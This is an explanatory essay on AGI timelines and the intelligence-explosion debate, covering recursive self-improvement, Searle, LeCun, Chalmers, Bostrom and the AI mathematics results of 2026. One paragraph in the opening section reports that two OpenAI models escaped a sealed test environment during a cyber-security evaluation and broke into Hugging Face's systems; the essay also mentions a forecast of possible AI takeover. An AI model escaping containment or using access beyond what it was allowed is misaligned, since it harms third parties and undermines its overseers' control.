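# Is the Singularity near? How to judge the arguments about AGI timelines and an intelligence explosion

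## What the claim that the Singularity is near can mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. For a long time the word was used mostly in science fiction and by a small group of futurists, but in 2026 the heads of large AI companies began using it to describe the present. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. Two months before Altman's remark, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity, and explained that the word meant "the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI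 products say about 'singularity'*).

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of these executives had defined the term and that hardly anyone had asked them to. The complaint is fair. Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing for Fortune, took Altman to mean that AI had surpassed humans, while a day later Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took the same remark to mean that AI could now improve itself. Altman's own statements also come in an order that would make no sense if the word referred to one measurable event. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was past the event horizon, the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. In July 2026 he said we were in the singularity. In December, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity'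 Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported that he had put humanity "on the eve of" it.

### Where the word comes from

Later writers trace the idea to an obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958), by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. He did not mention intelligent machines in this recollection.

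In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" rather than a "Singularity", and thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

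The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge linked the word "Singularity" to machine intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), credit Vinge with a precise definition with two features, repeated self-improvement and intelligence above the human level. The 1993 text is less precise and already contains the ambiguity in today's use of the word. Vinge calls superhumanity the essence of the Singularity in one place and the "intellectual runaway" its essence in another. Two of his four routes to superhumanity involve human brains (close links between people and computers,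 and improvements to human biology) rather than AI alone.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term "Singularity." In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) described it as a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and when people merge with their machines. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and the merger to come around 2045.

In mathematics, "singularity" has a strict sense: a quantity grows beyond every finite bound as it approaches a particular moment. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives the function 1/(1−t) as an example. Its value is 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it has no finite value at t = 1. An exponential function such as 2^t doubles with every unit of time but has a finite value at every date, and Walsh points out that many believers in a technological singularity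 argue only for growth of this kind. In Kurzweil's account, too, growth rates stay finite and only look vertical to people living through them. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses the word strictly, to mean infinite change in finite time, but adds that the laws of physics probably rule this out.

The debate in 2026 is about an intelligence explosion, not an actual infinity. In an intelligence explosion, AI accelerates AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less.

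What counts as evidence also depends on which sense of "singularity" is meant. Days before Altman's podcast, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment during a cyber-security evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The episode has some bearing on a singularity defined as a loss of human control, although Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI had still been able to shut the models down. It is irrelevant to a singularity defined as self-improvement because, as Riemer and Peter observe, the model was the same after the attack as before it.

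### Three claims that people run together

People who say that the Singularity is near usually make at least three claims. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive soon. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted; here it means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of skilled humans. The second claim is that AI will soon do most AI research, from proposing ideas to writing code, running experiments and drawing conclusions. The third claim is that this research will then accelerate itself, because every better system is also a better researcher.

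An engineer might expect AI to do most AI research by 2028 because so much of that research consists of writing code and checking test scores. The same engineer can doubt that AGI is close, since negotiations and murder trials don't produce such scores to train on. The engineer can also doubt that automating AI research would accelerate it, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the AI systems might have to wait for the same chips. A colleague might believe that automation would certainly accelerate AI research, but that machines are decades away from doing it. It is harder to expect AGI and deny that AI will do AI research, because AI research is itself cognitive work. But someone could still hold that position if they think the important advances come from a few exceptional people who are well above the level of skilled researchers.

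Walsh held one of these mixed positions in 2016. He predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but rejected the claim that runaway growth would follow.

Forecasters make the same distinction when they separate timelines from take-off. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Take-off is the course and speed of progress after AI can do most AI research, though Fortune (2025) explains it as the moment when AI begins to improve itself, with "slow" and "fast" versions. Kurzweil combined a fairly short timeline with a slow take-off, with about sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. Vinge expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would look like a month or two later, or a day or two.

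A timeline also means little until its author names the milestone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several that people forecast, including a system with particular abilities, a visible effect on the physical world, the moment when humans are no longer involved in AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two forecasters who choose different milestones can give dates years apart even if they agree about everything else.

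### How the systems work

Most of the later arguments depend on a few facts about how companies build AI systems. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers run text through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) at each position. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

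Developers make a reasoning model by training a pretrained model further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to a reward. They choose tasks whose results a program can check quickly and easily, such as a calculation with a known answer or code with tests. The model writes many attempts at each task, including the intermediate steps, and the training program makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Pretraining rewards matching existing text, most of it written by humans, while this later stage rewards a correct result even if no human ever reached it the same way. Many kinds of work have no such checker, and how far the skills carry over to them is disputed.

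An agent is a model that runs in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model produces (such as a web search or a command that runs code), adds the outcome to the model's input, and calls the model again. The goal is therefore outside the network, and the program has to supply it again in every cycle. Riemer and Peter give this point some weight.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Answering a question only uses the weights to compute an output. Changing them takes a separate training procedure, which needs a target or reward and much more memory and computation. Developers also want every user to get the version they tested. A model can draw on notes and earlier steps in its input, but doing so doesn't change its weights.

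Riemer and Peter conclude that today's AI cannot make itself smarter, which is correct for a single model in use. But Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better successor, not one that rewrites itself, and a model with frozen weights could in principle do that. Riemer and Peter accept that models already generate training data and write some of the software around them, but they reply that humans still start and run each round of this work. The open question is how far AI can take over the work of developing each new model.

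That work goes into two kinds of progress. Hardware progress means more or better chips, which provide more computation for training. Software progress means better algorithms, data and code, which yield a more capable model from the same computation. Effective compute combines the two. It is the amount of training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company trains with four times as much computation, and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute rises twelvefold. Hardware progress is slower because more chips require factories, power stations and years of construction, whereas a better algorithm can be used in the next experiment as soon as someone has written it. Much of the debate therefore concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would need no additional or better chips.

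Arguments about an intelligence explosion center on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. A company has an AI system that can do some of the work of AI research. It runs many copies, which write code, carry out experiments and suggest changes to the training method. The company uses the changes that work to train a new system, which is a better researcher than the old one, or is cheaper, so the company can run more copies. These copies then look for the next improvements. Each cycle takes time, because experiments occupy chips and a large training run lasts weeks or months. Each cycle also uses up some of the easier discoveries, so further improvements become harder to find. Progress accelerates if the gain in research ability outweighs this growing difficulty. Otherwise the loop continues, but progress stays steady or slows.

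### The two views

On the near view, AI already does a growing part of this work and will take over the rest within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the Superhuman AI Researcher as a milestone, an AI good enough that a company would rather keep only the AI than the best human team working without AI. In November 2026, after the evaluation group METR had reported from inside the AI company Anthropic and many forecasters had shortened their timelines, Mowshowitz put the chance of reaching this milestone in 2027 at somewhat below one half, lower than the group's own estimate. Mowshowitz would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 unless someone slows development down, and expects systems that can do all white-collar work to follow quickly after that. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, goes further and considers an AI takeover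 possible within 6 to 12 months. Hassabis takes the near view of AGI, which could come within four years or sooner according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), but that forecast alone implies nothing about how fast progress would be afterwards. Altman now describes "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as a button that nobody has pushed yet, and wants limits on how fast and how far it may go.

On the far view, humans drive the loop. Riemer and Peter argue that language models produce intelligent-sounding text that tempts people to assume a mind behind it, but that the goals, the curated data and the decision to train again all come from humans. They also reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people, since AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Marcus also doubts that there is a single scale, but expects superintelligence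 some day, most likely not in this decade, and points to employers who announced that AI would replace staff and then quietly hired people again. When Altman made the July remark, AI systems could by Marcus's count manage at most two of the ten achievements that Marcus had earlier set as tests for AGI. Walsh's 2016 objection is narrower and in some ways more awkward for the near view. Walsh grants that machines could have superhuman ability at many tasks, and denies only that this would make them good at improving their own ability to learn.

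A reader who wants to choose between these views has to answer a series of questions, and may well end up with the near view on some and the far view on others:

- Does it make any difference to the forecast whether language models understand or only simulate understanding?
- Why should AGI lead to a rapid take-off at all?
- How much of AI research can AI systems do, including the choice of which experiments are worth running?
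- Once they do it, does their research ability grow faster than new improvements become hard to find?
- How far do chips, data, training time and the tasks that only humans can do hold the loop back?
- Has AI sped up AI research already, and by how much?
- How do forecasters get from such evidence to a date?
- Would faster AI research also produce ability in other kinds of work, and change outside the laboratories?
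- What could happen in the next year or two that one view predicts and the other does not?

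## Whether it matters that language models only simulate intelligence

Many people who doubt that the Singularity is near argue that a language model produces text that looks like the result of thinking, but nothing in the machine thinks. Searle (1980) gave the classic version of this argument in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols purely by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too handles symbols only by their form, so running a program can't by itself be enough for understanding.

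The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system (the person, the rulebook and the scratch paper) understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the person memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside one head, and still nothing in it would understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this exchange ever since. Only the narrow conclusion of Searle's argument bears on AI forecasts, namely that a program can make a computer appear to understand language without real understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this from a broader conclusion, that human minds are not programs either and must come from biological processes.

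Searle also argued that a simulation of understanding wouldn't understand anything, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't drench anyone and a simulation of a fire doesn't burn down the neighborhood. But he conceded in the same paper that a machine can have abilities without understanding, which people who use the argument against AI forecasts tend to leave out. He wrote that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality" (intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather). Similarly, the person in the room performs exactly as well as a native speaker. Searle's claim is that performance doesn't prove understanding, and the thought experiment only works if the performance is perfect.

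The rainstorm comparison is therefore a poor guide to what AI systems can bring about. Rain and milk are substances, which computation can't produce, but an adding machine produces a real total that a shopkeeper can rely on. Computer code, proofs and designs for experiments are like that total. If a program finds a training method that halves the cost of a model, the saving is real regardless of what went on inside the program.

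### Two recent versions of the argument

Riemer and Peter's objections in their University of Sydney article are more practical than Searle's. Besides the fixed weights and the goals that come from outside, they point out that a model has no body. Humans learn continuously by acting and sensing what happens next, and their goals arise from the need to eat, sleep and belong. A model has no needs and no stake in anything, and between prompts it is "just a static mathematical object". Riemer and Peter expect a model to outdo nearly everyone at drafting a contract, writing code or explaining a diagnosis, but they refuse to rank machines and people on a single scale.

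Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes an engineering claim instead. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun called language models essentially a dead end on the way to human-level AI and said they lack a world model, a component that predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. A system with a world model can plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions and carrying out the best one. LeCun thinks a world model has to learn from video, audio and other noisy signals rather than from text. In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said language models also lack consistent memory and the ability to reason.

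LeCun has kept to this position as the models have improved. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun agreed that today's models are useful and have a market, but answered "Absolutely no" when asked whether they would lead to human-level intelligence. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that in July LeCun granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them essentially useless on video or industrial sensor data. LeCun argued that this gap is why there are still no domestic robots or level-five cars, which could drive themselves anywhere. In November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. According to Imperatrice's *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (2026), LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence",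 a funny sort of superintelligence. Driverless taxis do carry passengers in parts of some cities, so "can't drive" is too strong. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the question. AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded after leaving Meta, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, and Gamble's firm is one of its investors.

Searle's and LeCun's arguments don't support each other, though people often cite them together. A world model is also a program, so if Searle is right, LeCun's machines will understand nothing either, however well they plan. On LeCun's view, language models have a flaw that better engineering can repair, and it would show in what the models fail to do.

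### Does an intelligence explosion need understanding?

The feedback loop from AI research to better AI depends on whether the model's code runs and produces a better successor, not on whether the model understands what the code means.

Riemer and Peter's objections seem weaker when applied to this loop. Fixed weights don't stop it, because the improvement goes into the next model. The goal does come from outside, but AI companies have strong reasons to supply it. How much that dependence slows the loop depends on how often a person has to step in, and models can now work for long periods without anyone doing so. In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported the company's claim that almost all of them came from a single agent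 working from a single prompt. The lack of a body matters much less for writing software than for building chip factories. People still have a role in each round of training, but this reflects how the work is currently divided, and companies are trying to change it.

The philosopher David Chalmers had dealt with the general point long before in *The Singularity* (2010), which sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence "wholly in terms of behavior and behavioral dispositions", where behavior means a system's physical outputs. If machines produce outputs that appear superintelligent, they will transform the world whether or not they are conscious or truly intelligent. Chalmers thinks that Searle is wrong and that a machine with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have a mind, but the argument about an explosion doesn't rely on that.

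Chalmers also restates the argument without a single scale of intelligence, which answers the complaint about the ladder. The restatement has three conditions:

- There is some capacity G such that systems with more of it are proportionately better (or more than proportionately better) at creating systems with G.
- People can create systems that have more G than people have.
- There is another capacity H that people care about, and large enough increases in G always bring at least small increases in H.

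If all three hold and nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, G explodes and H explodes with it. Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example of G and some specific reasoning ability as an example of H. Skill at AI research would be a more direct choice for G. Machines could then improve explosively at AI research while remaining very bad at things a child can do, and nobody would have to decide whether they were "more intelligent" than people overall.

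The restatement also helps the sceptic by showing where the argument could fail. People who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others. Chalmers admits that it is far from trivial to assume the same of artificial systems, and Riemer and Peter's observation that models are brilliant at some tasks and useless at others is a reason to doubt it. An explosion in G might then bring very little H. Chalmers thinks an opponent's most promising target is the first condition, since each gain in ability might bring a smaller gain in the next generation, and this worry would apply equally to machines that genuinely understood things.

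A sceptic's best answer is that a system without understanding could behave as if it understood in a thought experiment, but not in practice. A system that has only absorbed the patterns of existing text might do well on familiar problems and fail on unfamiliar ones, and research consists largely of unfamiliar ones. Searle can't argue this way because he stipulated a perfect performance, but LeCun and Marcus can, and experiments can then test their claim. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) contrasts friendly conversation, in which an ordinary user takes a system's answers at face value, with aggressive probing by an expert who looks for what is missing. A forecaster can learn only from the probing, since friendly conversation doesn't look for failures. Rapaport also notes that AI must fall short in principle only if some essential part of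 cognition is uncomputable, and that there is no generally accepted argument that any part is. The serious disagreement is about what present methods can achieve.

### Apple's puzzles and what they measured

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a well-known attempt at aggressive probing. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models on four puzzles: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. The researchers chose puzzles over the usual mathematics tests because models may have seen those tests' questions in training, and because they could make a puzzle harder one step at a time without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move, so they could also see where a solution went wrong.

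On the easiest versions, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Sceptics most often quoted a result about Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped, and the models still failed at about the same number of disks.

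Some of this collapse comes from the number of moves required. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 255 moves for 8 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. It then has a 77 percent chance of a perfect solution with 8 disks, 36 percent with 10, and practically none with 15. Its success rate collapses even though it is equally accurate on every move. A test that requires every step of a long answer to be correct measures reliability over many steps, so failing it doesn't by itself show that a model can't reason.

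Critics also found a simpler fault in Apple's tests. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that listed the AI model Claude Opus as its first author, pointed out that models had scored zero on some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions also exceeded the output limit, and models that failed to list the moves could write a short program that generated them. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. But Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025) and confirmed its main complaint. When the River Crossing puzzles were solvable, models solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs of travelers. The researchers also found that Apple had been partly right, because models still had trouble with Tower of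 Hanoi at around eight disks, where the solution fit within the output limit.

That weakness soon stopped being an obstacle. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh call of a small language model and let several calls vote on it, so that isolated mistakes didn't spread. An agent that can run code doesn't need the voting, since it can solve the puzzle with a recursive program a few lines long. By the end of 2026, with AI systems producing machine-checked arguments millions of lines long, the puzzles are mostly of historical interest. They exposed a real defect in how models of 2025 carried out long procedures unaided, but the original paper's title claimed more than that.

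### Learning from few examples and learning on the job

To support a forecast by arguing that language models only simulate intelligence, a critic has to name an ability that AI research requires and the models lack. Critics often suggest four: learning from few examples, learning after deployment, producing new ideas, and working where nobody can check the answer quickly. A system could have or lack any of these abilities whether or not it has an inner life.

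Models clearly need far more text than people do. Riemer and Peter estimate that they need more than a human could read in a thousand lifetimes. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by early adolescence. A large model trains on more than ten trillion tokens, at least a hundred thousand times as many. The comparison is slightly unfair because a child also sees, hears and handles things, but nobody disputes that models need more text.

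A trained model can nevertheless pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its input. The ARC-AGI puzzles, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, test this ability. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of the first version. In December 2024 the company's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7 percent within the contest's cost limit, although it had trained on the public practice puzzles. Reinforcement learning also makes a shortage of examples less serious wherever a program can check results, because the model needs no worked solutions to copy. Needing many examples is still a handicap where experience is scarce and a company can't produce more of it. Even a rich laboratory, for instance, carries out only a few very large training runs. An experienced engineer learns something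 from each, but a model that had to see thousands before it could judge them well would have too few to learn from.

Riemer and Peter's strongest evidence concerns learning after deployment, since a model's weights stay fixed in use. A new employee is usually much better at the job after three months, while a deployed model can keep what it learns only in notes. Notes can help a lot, especially in formal work, where later sessions can use every lemma that a proof checker has accepted. They help less with skills that are hard to write down.

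This deficit affects how fast an AI-driven research program can move more than whether one is possible. A model may write a hundred times faster than a person, but it doesn't build up deep skills a hundred times faster, since those change only when the company trains a new version. The program can still run without any human researcher, but its pace depends on how quickly new models are released, which takes weeks or months. Anyone who expects a take-off within days, rather than rapid progress over several years, therefore has to explain how this deficit disappears.

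### New ideas, and the mathematics of 2026

Recent work in mathematics shows that language models can make discoveries. For a long time this was reasonable to doubt, because the models had learned from existing text and perhaps could only rearrange what people had already written. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) described AI's autonomous contributions to research mathematics, such as its work on the unit distance problem, as an existence proof that AI could make highly significant contributions. Much more evidence has appeared since then.

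On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's internal Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the following day. To measure the wider wave of results, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. How often papers mention a problem is an imperfect guide to its depth, but no plausible reordering would make a jump this large look like ordinary progress.

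OpenAI's October release gives a better idea of the success rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company's model tried about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372, roughly one in eleven. It solved 63 percent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 percent. Ninety of the 372 problems are on a list, compiled with AI, of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. On average, a result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which costs very roughly $100 to $1,000.

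AI systems do not seem to be merely good at searching for counterexamples, where one lucky find settles the matter. Counterexamples make up only 21 percent of OpenAI's results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they account for about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but is sceptical about how much it shows. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who also knows AI well, guided the work for months, and Marcus argues that nobody would have needed to guide it if AGI had arrived. The proof filled the equivalent of 250,000 pages and, as far as Marcus had heard, introduced no new technique or concept.

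Some of these points have held up better than others. Alpöge did steer the approach, but also wrote, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Most of the October results had no human guidance beyond the prompt. The complaint about length was fair for five days, until a version of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November. It was less than half a percent of the original 17 million lines, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

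Whether the proofs contain new ideas is harder to settle, partly because people haven't finished reading them. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that the 372 papers contain "clever new ideas". He expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with them once they understand them, though he knows of no direct practical use so far. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), gives a more specific example. A favorite trick of his replaces a geometric space called a manifold with an object from a different field, ergodic theory. The trick turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

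If finding an unexpected use for a known method counts as a new idea when a person does it, it should count here, even if the model only recombined an idea of Sauer's. Sauer also recalls a common saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them skillfully again and again. Nobody has yet shown that a model has founded a new branch of mathematics, which most mathematicians never do either.

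Human understanding is lagging behind AI's output. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving an AI proof of a problem they had posed and failed to solve years earlier. The researcher struggled to see the intuition behind the proof and asked the AI to look for faults in it. The AI found none, and the researcher eventually decided to prove the result independently. This lag is a loss for mathematics as a human pursuit, but it matters for the feedback loop only if people have to understand one step before the machines can take the next. Aaronson points out that people could also hand AI models the task of understanding and applying the ideas.

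All this refutes one version of the simulation claim, that language models can only produce plausible variations on existing text. A system with that limit would not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps however plausible they look. People may still call the process simulated reasoning, but they can no longer conclude from this that the results will be old or wrong.

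The results are weaker evidence that AI can choose good questions, because human mathematicians had posed these problems, often generations ago, and had already picked out the interesting ones. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that AI is mining the stock of good, fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". If AI systems turn out to be as good at posing fruitful problems as they are at solving them, they will replenish the stock. Otherwise, the pace of the last six months depends on a supply that took humans a long time to build.

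### Answers that nobody can check quickly

Marcus's most important point is that the proof relied on tools that have no equivalent in biology or business. Alpöge and Claude used Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that hundreds, if not thousands, of people wrote over many years. The proof reminds Marcus of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and changed little outside chess.

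The comparison with Deep Blue is only half right. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers letters; the specialized part is the checker. And according to Leech and colleagues, only 42 percent of OpenAI's October results came with a full formal certificate in Lean, so in most cases people had to judge at least part of the model's argument.

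Yet even an informal proof is unusually easy to check, because experts who disagree about one can go through it line by line and will normally end up agreeing. Checking is easier still for the unsolved problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, where a program can test any proposed solution. A company can use such a program to train a model on millions of attempts, and the model can use it to discard bad ideas as it works. Tax returns and contract negotiations offer neither advantage.

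AI research lies between these extremes. Anyone can time a piece of code to see whether it runs faster, and a model's test score is available within hours. But researchers need an expensive training run to find out whether a change that helped a small model will also help a large one. Even then, they may not know whether a line of research deserves a year of a laboratory's chips.

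## Why AGI is expected to lead to a rapid take-off, and the general objections

The expectation that AGI would lead to a rapid take-off goes back to Good's 1965 argument, and Chalmers spells out the step that makes it recursive. Suppose people build a machine that is better than any person at designing machines. It can design a better machine than any that people can design, and since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, which is why Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

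This reasoning doesn't establish how large each step is or how long it takes. Each machine could be better than the last even if the gains shrank towards zero or each generation took a century. Most later writing about take-off is an attempt to fill this gap or to show that nobody has filled it.

### The argument premise by premise

Chalmers's version has three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon afterwards. The third is that superintelligence will follow soon after that, which Chalmers describes as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers defines "soon" as within decades, although he thought that years would not be an unreasonable guess, so his conclusion is much weaker than the claim that AGI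 would lead to superintelligence within months.

How easily human-level AI can be made more intelligent depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain in software is not obviously extendible, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Walsh replied in 2016 that progress in learning algorithms had been neither quick nor easy, and that these algorithms often reach a ceiling on a particular task. Progress since then has supported Chalmers on this point, though human developers made most of the improvements.

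The step to superintelligence in Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than the one before, a hundred generations multiply the original ability by almost 14,000. If the gain is 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Both are cases of recursive self-improvement, so self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee large gains. For Chalmers's argument to work, the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

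Chalmers's evidence for it is thin. He argues that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to create the computer, and an average person would have created nothing comparable. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that the returns hold up later. The example also doesn't separate intelligence from design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to do what he did. Limiting the example to design ability doesn't solve the problem, because it is far from obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

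### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one further unit of improvement. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise sharply once much of the effort comes from the AI itself, a point that *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, calls the crossover.

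In Bostrom's worked example, outside effort alone doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months, and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Let I be the system's intelligence, equal to 1 at the crossover, when its own effort matches the effort from outside. Then

dI/dt = a × (1 + I) × I, with a = (ln 2)/18 per month.

The total effort is (1 + I), and dividing it by a recalcitrance of 1/I is the same as multiplying it by I. Intelligence doubles after about 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level shortly before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

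The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays at its crossover level, the same system's intelligence only triples in 18 months, and its growth approaches an ordinary exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system's intelligence slightly more than doubles in that time, and its growth approaches a roughly constant amount per month.

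Bostrom defended the idea of falling recalcitrance by arguing that computers had doubled in capacity about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort actually rose steeply. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Capacity also isn't the same as intelligence. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. These criticisms are convincing, and the 18-month explosion deserves no weight in a forecast. The ratio itself is still useful if someone estimates recalcitrance instead of guessing it.

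### A workforce that can be copied

The most prominent recent version of the argument is based on the number of researchers rather than on a scale of intelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the growth of a research workforce made up of AI systems. This process can start without a genius-level machine. A human expert takes decades to educate, but a company that has trained one expert-level system can run as many copies as its chips allow, in parallel and around the clock.

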